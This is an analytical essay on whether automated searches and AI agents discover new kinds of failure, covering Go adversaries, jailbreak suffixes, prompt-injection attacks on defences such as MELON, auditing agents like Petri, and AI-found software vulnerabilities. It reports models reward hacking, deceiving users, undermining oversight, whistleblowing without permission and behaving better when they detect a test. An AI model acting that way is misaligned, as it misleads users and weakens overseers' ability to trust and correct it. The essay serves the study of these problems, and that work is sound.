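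Recent studies of attacks on language models report figures for variety, but none of these figures measures novelty against published work. Wang and colleagues report that their attackers covered 27.63% more of a fixed grid than earlier methods did. They also mention EvoJail, a 2026 search that balances effectiveness against variety in the terms its prompts use. Mitra reports only "10+" different pairings of strategy and encoding per model, so many of the 36 filled cells probably differ only in prompt length. Lu and colleagues' check for interestingly new tasks compared them only with earlier tasks from the same search.

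A literature search can make a new failure look old or an old one look new, because people use the same words for different things and different words for the same thing. In 2018, a search for "prototype pollution" would have turned up years of complaints about untidy JavaScript, though Olivier Arteau's attack was new. A search for "format string" would have missed the csh crash of 1990, which Miller and colleagues had classified under "interaction effects". Measuring the embedding distance from each find to the nearest published attack could automate the search, but it would bring back the problem of the pirate and the grandmother. Some techniques are also missing from the literature because the people who use them keep them secret.

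Experts can look past how a failure is described to its mechanism, but their time is scarce. Su and colleagues note that human judgements of variety are costly and practical only for small collections, and that they can be swayed by the quality of the writing. Judgements of novelty probably share these weaknesses and also require broad knowledge of earlier work. Experts may also have a stake in the answer, as AMD did when it classified the false completions in its own processors. It would help if several outside experts judged each failure separately, without knowing whether a person or a machine found it.

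Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping an unpublished technique secret and checking whether the search finds it, as Kettle did in a rediscovery test of his desync system. If it does, the system can't have copied the technique from its training data, although that data may have described all the technique's components. Lu and colleagues make a weaker version of this argument, based on the date when GPT-4o's training data ended.

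Such tests are hard to repeat, because each one needs an unpublished discovery and later models may learn the answer once it is public. The tester also has to choose a target and an oracle without revealing the technique. A search that fails the test may have found something else new, but someone would still have to recognise it.

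## Have automated searches found new kinds of failure in AI systems?

The best-documented candidate for a new kind of failure comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last of the empty points next to it, called liberties. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

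Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply. It faced early, weak versions first and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

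The first adversary won through a technicality in the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while a few of its own stones were still in KataGo's territory, so KataGo got no points for that territory. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary against the patched version. The search then found a deeper problem, just as fixing a shallow crash in a program can let a fuzzer reach deeper bugs.

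The new adversary builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would see the danger easily. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

The results below are for KataGo without the patch. A visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines while looking ahead.

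| KataGo's look-ahead per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a good move in each of five positions where it had gone wrong, and it chose a losing move in all five. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a weakness rather than by playing Go well.

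Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

Go programs other than KataGo also have this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, and other people have since used the attack on several more programs.

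### Had anyone noticed the weakness before?

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness, and they didn't know of it themselves until they had trained the adversary. Players did know of other weaknesses, such as ladders, which are simple chases across the board whose outcome depends on stones far away. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had dealt with ladders by adding separate code to read them.

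Wu had also tested ELF and Leela Zero on positions with rings a couple of years earlier, and found that both had great trouble with them. But apparently nobody knew that an opponent could create these positions repeatedly. In a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the weakness must have seemed harmless.

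Wu also suggests that the error may come from how KataGo counts a group's liberties. Its network passes information only between neighbouring points, so it may count by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for stones in a line, but in a ring the total can go round again and count six liberties as twelve. A group close to capture would then look safe. In support, Wu found that editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the rest of the fight stays the same. He was over 70% confident in the general idea.

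Someone had noticed the misjudgement, but not the attack. Nobody had built the search to look for rings, since its only goal was to win. The oracle was the final score, which recorded the wins but not the reasons for them, so people had to study the games to see what they had in common.

By the test in the first section, the ring attack is a new kind of failure, though a narrow one. A sceptic could call it an instance of something known, because Adam Gleave and colleagues had already trained adversaries in 2020 that beat simulated robots by behaving strangely. But knowing that adversaries can win this way gave nobody a means of detecting or preventing the ring attack. The attack also recurs across independently trained programs, and no other automated search of an AI system has found a stronger example of a new kind of failure.

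### What happened when people tried to fix it

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using rings.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences much more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which had been running for a year by then. Their adversary beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits and 65% at 4,096. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same adversary still won 27% at 65,536 visits. The adversary nearly always formed the same shape inside the ring, so the extra training may have removed some versions of the attack.

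The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a new adversary outside the arms race, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. The new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. This adversary also used rings, but with many stones that KataGo seemed able to capture on its next move.

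The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in which information can travel directly between distant points. An adversary still beat the new program with rings, which suggests that passing counts between neighbours does not fully explain the weakness. Wu's other explanation, that large rings are too rare in training for a program to learn to handle them, could still be right.

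The same project found a second candidate. To encourage variety, Tseng and colleagues restarted from an early version of the original adversary and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new adversary won without using rings. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and needed to recapture one, but the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. The adversary had made the fate of a large group depend on that recapture. The paper gives the adversary's win rate at 512 visits as 91% in one place and 75% in another. The attack worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

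Tseng and colleagues call this attack qualitatively new, and nobody had set up the search to look for it. The oracle again recorded only wins. The case is weaker than the one for rings because the researchers demonstrated the attack only on KataGo.

Before these results, a participant in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* had observed that every attack so far fell into a clear category, such as passing or rings, so KataGo might learn to handle them one by one until nothing obvious remained. Only one clearly new category has appeared since then, which gives this idea some support. But attacks in the old category have kept appearing in new shapes, and each repair covered only the shapes KataGo had trained on.

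### Exploits that nobody asked for

Some automated searches find failures while looking for something else. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of stories from researchers who use simulated evolution, a search that repeatedly alters its best solutions and keeps the improvements. In one story, Robert Feldt was evolving a program to bring landing aircraft gently to a stop. The evolved program applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In another, a program playing a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board made moves extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, crashed, and forfeited.

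Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures that walked and swam, warned in 1994 that they would exploit any bug in the physics that gave them free energy.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw similar behaviour in 2019, when they trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. After many more games, the seekers began climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground. The hiders also found a way to force ramps out through the walls of the play area.

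The bugs were mostly of familiar types, such as number overflow and exhausted memory, but none of these researchers had designed their search to find bugs. The scoring rule counted the failures as successes, so a person had to look at the winning solution and realise that something was wrong. A scoring rule that rewards a failure can still be useful, because it brings the failure to the top of the results.

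The general pattern, in which a program gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is now called reward hacking. It may have a better claim to being new than any of the bugs. In 1983, Douglas Lenat described a rule that his program Eurisko had invented and that quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. The rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Searches like Eurisko produced some of the first examples of reward hacking in software, before researchers had a name for it, though the idea wasn't wholly new because people have always cheated on targets.

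### Nonsense suffixes and glitch tokens

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues got language models to answer requests they would normally refuse by adding a string of apparent gibberish to the end. To find these strings, a program used the model's internal calculations to estimate which replacements of individual tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) would make the model more likely to start by agreeing. It tested several hundred candidates, kept the best, and repeated the process. Some strings found on freely available models also worked on commercial chatbots.

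A person would be very unlikely to type such a string by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the method usually uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix.

But this was a variant of earlier work. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues had used a similar method to find nonsense phrases that made GPT-2 produce racist text. Both methods build on research on images. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser to find changes to a picture that were too small for people to see but made a neural network mislabel it. Others had already described ways of adjusting emails to get past spam filters, so tuning an input to fool a classifier was not new, but it was surprising that such a small change could do it.

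Szegedy and colleagues had set the optimiser to find small changes that produced a wrong label, and they could confirm each result by comparing labels. They therefore knew fairly well what they were looking for, unlike Wang and colleagues with the rings. The search still had to be automated, because nobody could have worked out by hand how to adjust thousands of pixels at once.

Automated methods led indirectly to the discovery of glitch tokens. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were using such methods to generate prompts and to group a model's tokens by similarity. They noticed that some odd tokens kept appearing in the results, including what turned out to be Reddit usernames. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these tokens, the responses included different words, evasions and even insults. The likely cause is that these strings appeared often enough in the text used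 to build the vocabulary for each to get its own token, but so rarely in the text used to train the model that it never learned how to handle them.

This seems to have been a new kind of failure, or at least one that few people knew about. The software wasn't looking for failures and had no oracle for them, so most of the credit belongs to two people who were curious about a strange list. Much as with prototype pollution, a tool came later. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo showed how to search a model's weights for tokens that training had barely affected, then confirm the results by asking the model to repeat each token. They found such tokens in a wide range of models.

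### Human against automated attackers

People found the best-known kinds of attack on language models by writing prompts by hand. In September 2022, Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated prompt injection against GPT-3, and Simon Willison named it the next day. After ChatGPT came out that November, users quickly found that it would answer forbidden questions while playing a character. Automated attack methods had existed since at least February 2022, when Perez and colleagues published theirs. But their classifier looked for offensive replies, so it would not have flagged a polite reply that followed an injected instruction.

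Nasr and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. In most computer security, they write, people devise the best attacks, and algorithms do so only when the attack can be stated as a simple search problem. Image classifiers were an exception, because simple algorithms could fool them much more reliably than people could. Researchers then expected the same of language models, but it didn't happen. Wording is harder to search than pixels because a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect.

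They also compared the two kinds of attacker directly, using 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost every attack. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them over 90% of the time.

One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers used MAP-Elites, the grid-based search that Rainbow Teaming also adapts. A language model wrote new attacks based on earlier ones, and a second model scored them from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition for human attackers, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

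This comparison favours the human participants, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, whereas the search had a single run of at most 800 queries and might have done much better with several runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two participants. The search therefore did about as well as one dedicated person, but not as well as all the participants combined.

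For kinds of failure, what the search tried matters more than how often it succeeded. It tried different encodings, languages and file formats, and disguises such as fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues write that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy. This was not a systematic review, but they know the field well and had good reason to report a new strategy if they had seen one.

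The most inventive result was an attack on a defence called MELON, which runs an AI agent twice. The second time, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless summarising task, and it raises an alarm if the agent still takes any of the same actions. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon wrote hidden instructions that applied only during the user's real task. This raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%. Malicious software has long used a similar trick, behaving innocently when it detects that someone is analysing it.

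Another of their automated attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, exploited its scoring method, as Eurisko had. In one test it learned that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This revealed almost nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues sensibly checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases, but this check could also discard a real failure that looks like a scoring error.

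### Auditing agents

Auditing agents are meant to look more broadly at how a model behaves than the attackers above, which look for ways past a known defence. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the most widely used one. A person writes a seed instruction, which might put the target model in charge of a company's email and let it come across evidence of fraud. An auditor model then invents the details. It can message the target, make up tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts against a rubric.

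Anthropic first tested Petri on a large scale with 14 models and 111 seed instructions. The models deceived users, undermined human oversight, reported wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, and helped people misuse them. All of these were already known concerns. Anthropic had described unauthorised whistleblowing in one of its own models five months before it released Petri.

The seeds therefore seem to have determined most of the kinds of failure Petri found. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for a later version with more than 170 built-in seeds, presents it as a way to test "concrete alignment hypotheses", which means that the user already has a failure in mind and Petri doesn't have to supply one. This makes Petri very useful for comparing models, and according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 has been tested with it.

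Petri still leaves more room for surprises than a grid of prompts, because its auditor reacts to whatever the target does and produces a whole conversation that a person can read for problems missing from the rubric. One odd finding from the first trial was that models sometimes reported a company for plainly harmless conduct, such as putting clean water into the sea. But this finding refines a known concern, and people had to write the harmless scenarios to discover the behavior.

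This kind of search can also miss failures when the target model recognises that it is being tested. If a simulated company looks fake, a model may behave better than it would in a real one, so a transcript without failures is weak evidence that the model would behave well in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new seeds. Fuzzers rarely have this problem, because most programs run the same way whether or not they are being tested.

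Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains "investigator agents" to find prompts that bring out a particular behaviour. As with Petri, someone has to describe the behaviour before the search begins. In work on OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the lab's researchers first found that a pre-release version of the model often claimed to have run code on a computer it didn't have. They then built an agent to produce many more such conversations, which helped them study how the model defended its claims.

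The obvious remedy is to generate the seeds automatically. *AlphaPetri*, a proposal based on a small pilot, evolves them and claims to match human-written seeds at low cost. That would save work, but it wouldn't show that the evolved seeds uncover new kinds of failure.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct test in July 2025. They gave an agent a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw, and asked the agent to find out what was wrong without telling it what to look for. A single agent identified the flaw in about 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to about 42%. The people marking the answers already knew the flaw, so they could not have scored a search for a natural flaw that nobody knew about in the same way.

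## Can language-model agents invent new attack techniques?

Kettle began his work on the HTTP Terminator, the language-model system that invents HTTP desync attacks, by giving language models a problem he had already solved with an unpublished technique for studying websites. He wanted to see whether they would arrive at the same solution. As in Anthropic's test of its auditing agents, the tester already knew the answer.

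On a large website, the front-end server often alters a request before passing it to the back-end. An attacker would like to know how, but can't see the altered request from outside. Kettle's technique detects these changes using the limit that almost every server sets on header length. In his example, the back-end accepted a header of 64,040 letter As and rejected one of 64,041. When he replaced two of the As with a particular pair of bytes, the back-end accepted at most 64,030 As alongside them, so the front-end must have turned those two bytes into ten.

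| What the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A general question about how to detect such changes | 0% |
| A narrower question about Unicode characters in headers, with one easy answer ruled out | 5% |
| The narrower question plus a related idea | 0% |
| The same, with a newer model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30% |

The related idea came from Kettle's earlier work. One part of a domain name can have at most 63 bytes, so he had compared how long a server took to handle a 63-byte name and a 64-byte one to find out whether it was trying to connect. He developed the new technique after realising that any length limit can reveal hidden behaviour. The older models kept proposing timing attacks instead.

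The 30% result is good evidence that a model can take the last step of an invention. But Kettle had picked the problem, narrowed it, and given the model the idea he had started from himself. He could also recognise the right answer at once. At a success rate of 5%, anyone else would have had to test about twenty plausible suggestions to find one that worked.

### From web standards to working attacks

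The HTTP Terminator automates this testing, but it needed better ideas to test. When Kettle directly asked a model for novel requests that might confuse a web server, its first suggestion was the textbook desync, a request that states two different lengths for the same message. He then split 138 technical standards for the web and email into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. Each prompt contained one fragment and asked for up to five requests inspired by it. After removing duplicates, he had 30,000 candidate triggers. He kept the fragments short because longer material tended to dominate the model's answers, as the timing idea had.

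One fragment, about sending data early on a resumed connection, led to a request with an obscure header called Early-Data. The request caused a desync on only one website. By Kettle's rule of thumb, that is more likely a one-off bug than a research discovery.

The system tried the triggers on 30,000 websites whose owners allow such testing, and sent each site less than one request per second. A trigger counted as working if it changed the answer to an unrelated request. The system then repeated the attack in several known formats. If one of these produced a third distinct answer, the desync belonged to a known type. Most of the searches in earlier sections leave people to sort known types from new ones.

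About 700 targets were vulnerable, including banks and government systems. The most successful trigger used the content type mentioned in the first section, which is meant for server responses. This content type marks where its content ends, and the model had suggested hiding the attack after that mark. That version didn't work on any site. A much simpler request with the same content type and no end mark did work, so the model had chosen a useful content type for the wrong reason.

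The system also improved a known way of exploiting desyncs, in which the back-end sends one response too many and the attacker receives a response meant for someone else. The extra response often arrives too early, and the front-end closes the connection. Kettle had an agent propose sixteen fixes, and agents and ordinary code tested each one on every target. The only one that survived testing leaves the hidden request one byte short, so the back-end doesn't answer until the next visitor's request arrives.

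All these finds are original, but they are variants of the class that Kettle built the search to look for.

A smaller experiment had less success with the same approach. *Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*, by xclow3n, describes using a model to find gaps and contradictions in web standards and turn them into test requests for 23 servers. The 55 findings included eight exploitable bugs, three false positives, and two bugs already reported by other researchers. xclow3n writes that the model found the individual faults, but he worked out every exploitable combination of servers himself. This was his first serious attempt to use AI for this kind of research, so the results may understate what the models could do. His tests also started with single servers, whereas Kettle's ran on live websites, where a trigger counted only if it affected another request.

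### Shared-parser confusion

Kettle's most surprising results came from the cascade, the stage that uses each finding to generate more. It began by accident when a bug in his test code garbled a request, causing an investment website to leak part of its memory. The oracle detected this only because the leak happened to change the site's response.

Kettle therefore added a check for responses that mixed text with binary data. It flagged a site that sent two responses to a single request, a behavior he calls response forking. This may be a new kind of desync, since it doesn't require two servers to disagree about a request's length, but he has not managed to exploit it. Further checks exposed a previously unknown vulnerability in Apache Traffic Server, triggered by a request that the model had designed for a different attack. At every step, Kettle had to interpret an odd response and decide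 what to check for next.

He then tried to automate the interpretation. For each find, he gave a model the evidence and the fragment that had inspired it, and asked for one to three explanations. He also asked whether any explanation had consequences beyond the desync, and told the model to extrapolate as far as it could. The resulting new triggers led to little. But for the content type that had exposed 200 sites, the model noted that the rule for this type was meant for responses, adding: "A parser that shares code between requests and responses will misapply it to requests."

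In some runs, the agent concluded more generally that an attacker could use a request to exploit any feature meant for responses. Kettle saw that this idea might apply widely. It explained behaviour that had puzzled him, such as servers acting on a Set-Cookie header in a request, when only servers are supposed to send that header. He named the idea shared-parser confusion and searched the web for earlier versions. The closest was an attack by the researcher Orange Tsai, who had used the Location header, normally part of a response, to make the Apache web server send requests on an attacker's behalf. Kettle considers the overlap partial because Tsai did not extend the idea to other servers.

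By the three questions, this is a serious candidate for a new class. Someone had already described one case on one server, but apparently not the general mechanism. Kettle had built the system to look for desyncs, although his last prompt asked for ideas beyond them. The oracle detected the desyncs but didn't explain them. People had to work out the mechanism for csh, Zenbleed and AMD's false completions, but here a language model wrote the first explanation. Kettle still had to pick it out from the model's other suggestions and see why it mattered. He writes that neither he nor the system would have found it alone.

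The description is also specific enough that a tester can list the features reserved for responses and try each one in a request, which nobody had an obvious reason to do before. There is less evidence outside desync. The content type works on several different servers, but Kettle's claim that the class will produce many other attacks is still a forecast.

He also has a stake in the result he is judging. He built the system and did the literature search himself. His employer, PortSwigger, makes Burp Suite, a set of tools for testing websites, and has used what he learned in one of its new products. His long experience with desync and his release of the system for others to examine are real safeguards, but other web security experts should confirm that the class is new before anyone treats it as settled.

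### Thousands of flaws of known kinds

Other agents in 2026 produced far more findings. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes NOVA, a system from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In two months, NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities, only 85 of which matched anything in public records. Just 8% of the reported vulnerabilities were memory errors, calculation errors or exhausted resources, the kinds that fuzzers handle well. The rest included missing permission checks, code injection, prototype pollution, and path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the folder it should use.

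The 8% is partly due to Unit 42's choice of projects. C and C++, the languages in which most memory errors occur, accounted for only 39 of the projects and 14% of the findings. Still, NOVA finds many failures that never cause a crash.

The categories Zou names are all familiar. An attack in a familiar category could still use a new mechanism, but NOVA's method makes that unlikely. Its agents identify where outside input enters a program and which dangerous operations that input might reach, such as opening a file or running a command, then look for a path between the two. People had to know those operations were dangerous before they could build the search around them.

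Outsiders can't check the findings. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 has not named an affected project, published a CVE number or said when it reported any flaw to the developers. Zou's report also promotes a Palo Alto Networks product that blocks attacks on unpatched software. More than half the findings came from 82 of the projects, so they are less widespread than the total suggests.

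One of Zou's smaller results, a comparison of several language models on 14 projects, may be more informative. The most productive model found 235 flaws, 185 of which no other model found. So little overlap suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered, by the same reasoning ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species.

Anthropic gave its agents more freedom. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that essentially asked agents to find a security vulnerability in a program. Each agent started from a different file and could read the code, run the program and test its suspicions. AddressSanitizer confirmed the results for memory errors.

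The oldest bug they had found by April was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When part of a transmission goes missing, the receiving computer reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. One sequence of steps would delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new one to it, which crashes the machine. This should have been impossible, because the range had to start both before the gap and after the last byte received.

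OpenBSD compared two positions by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. Suppose the result had only four bits, so that it ran from −8 to 7 and larger values wrapped around. The gap starts at 2, the last byte received is 5, and an attacker claims that a range starts at 12. Since 12 − 5 is 7, which is positive, OpenBSD places 12 after 5. But 12 − 2 is 10, which wraps around to −6, so OpenBSD also places 12 before 2. An attacker could do the same with the 32-bit numbers that OpenBSD actually used.

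This find is ingenious, but it consists of a missing check, an integer overflow and a null pointer, all of which appear in some form in OSS-Fuzz's records. The agents also found a 16-year-old write outside an array in the video library FFmpeg, which people had fuzzed heavily, and a 17-year-old stack overflow in FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take over certain servers. Carlini and colleagues don't claim to have found new classes of vulnerability. They write that the model's attack techniques are well understood, and that most human experts reuse known classes too.

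This account comes from Anthropic itself, and when Anthropic published it, developers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic released cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which can later be used to prove that the reports existed, but not that they were good. For an independent view of severity, it hired security professionals to review 198 reports, and they gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of cases.

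The agents also found logic bugs, such as ways to log in without a password. AddressSanitizer can't confirm these, so the model has to compare what the code does with what its developers evidently meant it to do. Attackers can use this ability as well. According to ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*, Google found criminals preparing to use what it believes was the first AI-built exploit for an unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed two-factor login through an exception that a developer had written into the code.

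A model that can infer a program's purpose is a much broader oracle than a crash detector, because nobody has to write a rule for each violation. It would probably help less with a side effect that the designers thought harmless, such as the one Spectre exploits.

More reports also mean less time for each. *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026. The database PostgreSQL 19 came out in November, two months later than usual, mainly because its developers had to handle flaws reported with the help of AI. A maintainer with forty reports to read may well fix an unfamiliar bug without asking whether its cause is new.

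### Old weaknesses that became usable

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the language behind most of the world's websites, released an urgent fix for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) explains that both arise when PHP hits a serious error partway through a request, such as running out of memory. PHP can then leave behind half-prepared data, which the next request treats as valid. An attacker can use this to write to a server's memory and eventually run commands on that server.

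One of the two discoveries was unplanned. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early* reports that Sagi Tzadik of the security company Wiz asked an agent whether a weakness in WordPress would also work against Drupal, another system for building websites. Eight hours later, the agent answered that the weakness didn't work there, but that it had come across a problem in PHP itself. Tzadik at first assumed that the model was wrong. His team confirmed the flaw, then spent several days figuring out how it worked. The security firm Calif had separately used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a related flaw.

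In Wiz's case, nobody had designed the search to look for this flaw, and the agent recognised it before anyone there did. But the kind of failure was old. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) identifies both flaws as memory-safety bugs. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers identified some of the underlying issues in 2024 and judged them too complex to exploit. According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, says the first warnings about this class of bug came decades ago.

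The agents' main contribution was therefore to turn a weakness experts had dismissed into a practical attack. This matters to anyone who sorts bugs by how hard they are to exploit, because old bugs classed as harmless may no longer be harmless.

HTTP/2 Bomb, the attack from the first section that fills a web server's memory, also came from material that people had set aside. It combines two methods. The first exploits an HTTP/2 feature that lets a browser store a header on the server once and then refer to it with very little data. Each reference can make the server allocate far more memory than the size of the data sent. The second method keeps the request open by signalling that the browser isn't ready for the response, so the server can't release the memory. TechNadu's *OpenAI Codex Uncovers HTTP/2 Bomb DoS Exploit* traces both methods to vulnerabilities catalogued in 2016.

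The amount of memory the attack ties up is roughly

memory held = data sent per second × amplification × seconds held

A home connection of 100 megabits per second carries 12.5 megabytes per second. If each byte sent takes up 70 bytes of server memory, and the server frees them after a tenth of a second, the attack ties up at most about 88 megabytes at a time. If the attacker can keep the requests open for 40 seconds, it ties up 35 gigabytes. Enterprise Security Tech reports that four servers ran out of memory within about 10 to 45 seconds in Calif's tests.

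Calif credits its researcher Quang Luong with the discovery, in a write-up that The Mail Archive partly reproduces. But it also credits Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with reading the servers' code, recognising that the two methods could be combined and building the attack. The developers of H2O, another web server, also described the attack as a combination of these two methods in an advisory carried by Openwall (2026).

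The person who wrote Calif's announcement had helped to break an earlier form of header compression and had reviewed the replacement that became part of HTTP/2, but missed this attack. Even after Codex had built it, Calif reported it to the makers of one server and then "more or less forgot about it". The team realised that other servers might be vulnerable too only later, while clearing a backlog.

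### Can a combination of old parts be a new kind of failure?

As the first section explained, Spectre combined known techniques but was a new class of attack, because the combination did something the parts could not do alone. Each part of HTTP/2 Bomb could already use up a server's resources, and the combination only does so much faster.

Another test is whether a defence against one part of an attack would stop the whole attack. It would for HTTP/2 Bomb, which supports calling it a variant. Calif recommends limiting both the number of headers in a request and how long a stalled request can stay open, and either limit would remove one of the two factors that make the attack work.

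The best argument for calling the attack new is that it exposed a mistake in the standard itself. Calif points out that the standard treats the danger as amplification and ignores how long the server holds the memory. Five separately written servers shared the resulting weakness. That is a more general discovery than a bug in one program, but it was already well known that a client can tie up a server by responding slowly.

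Agents are well suited to searching for combinations. A thousand known techniques form 499,500 pairs, far more than any expert could consider, and most pairs will be useless. An agent that has read about all thousand techniques can go through a server's code and discard most of the pairs without running anything. Agents can recombine more than exploits. In 2026, the Claudini project used one to improve the algorithms that generate attacks on language models.

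The promising pairs still need an oracle to show whether they work. For HTTP/2 Bomb, measuring the server's memory use was enough. An agent that combined the parts of Spectre in 2017 would have seen a program run normally and return the right answer, unless it also had a reason to time the cache.
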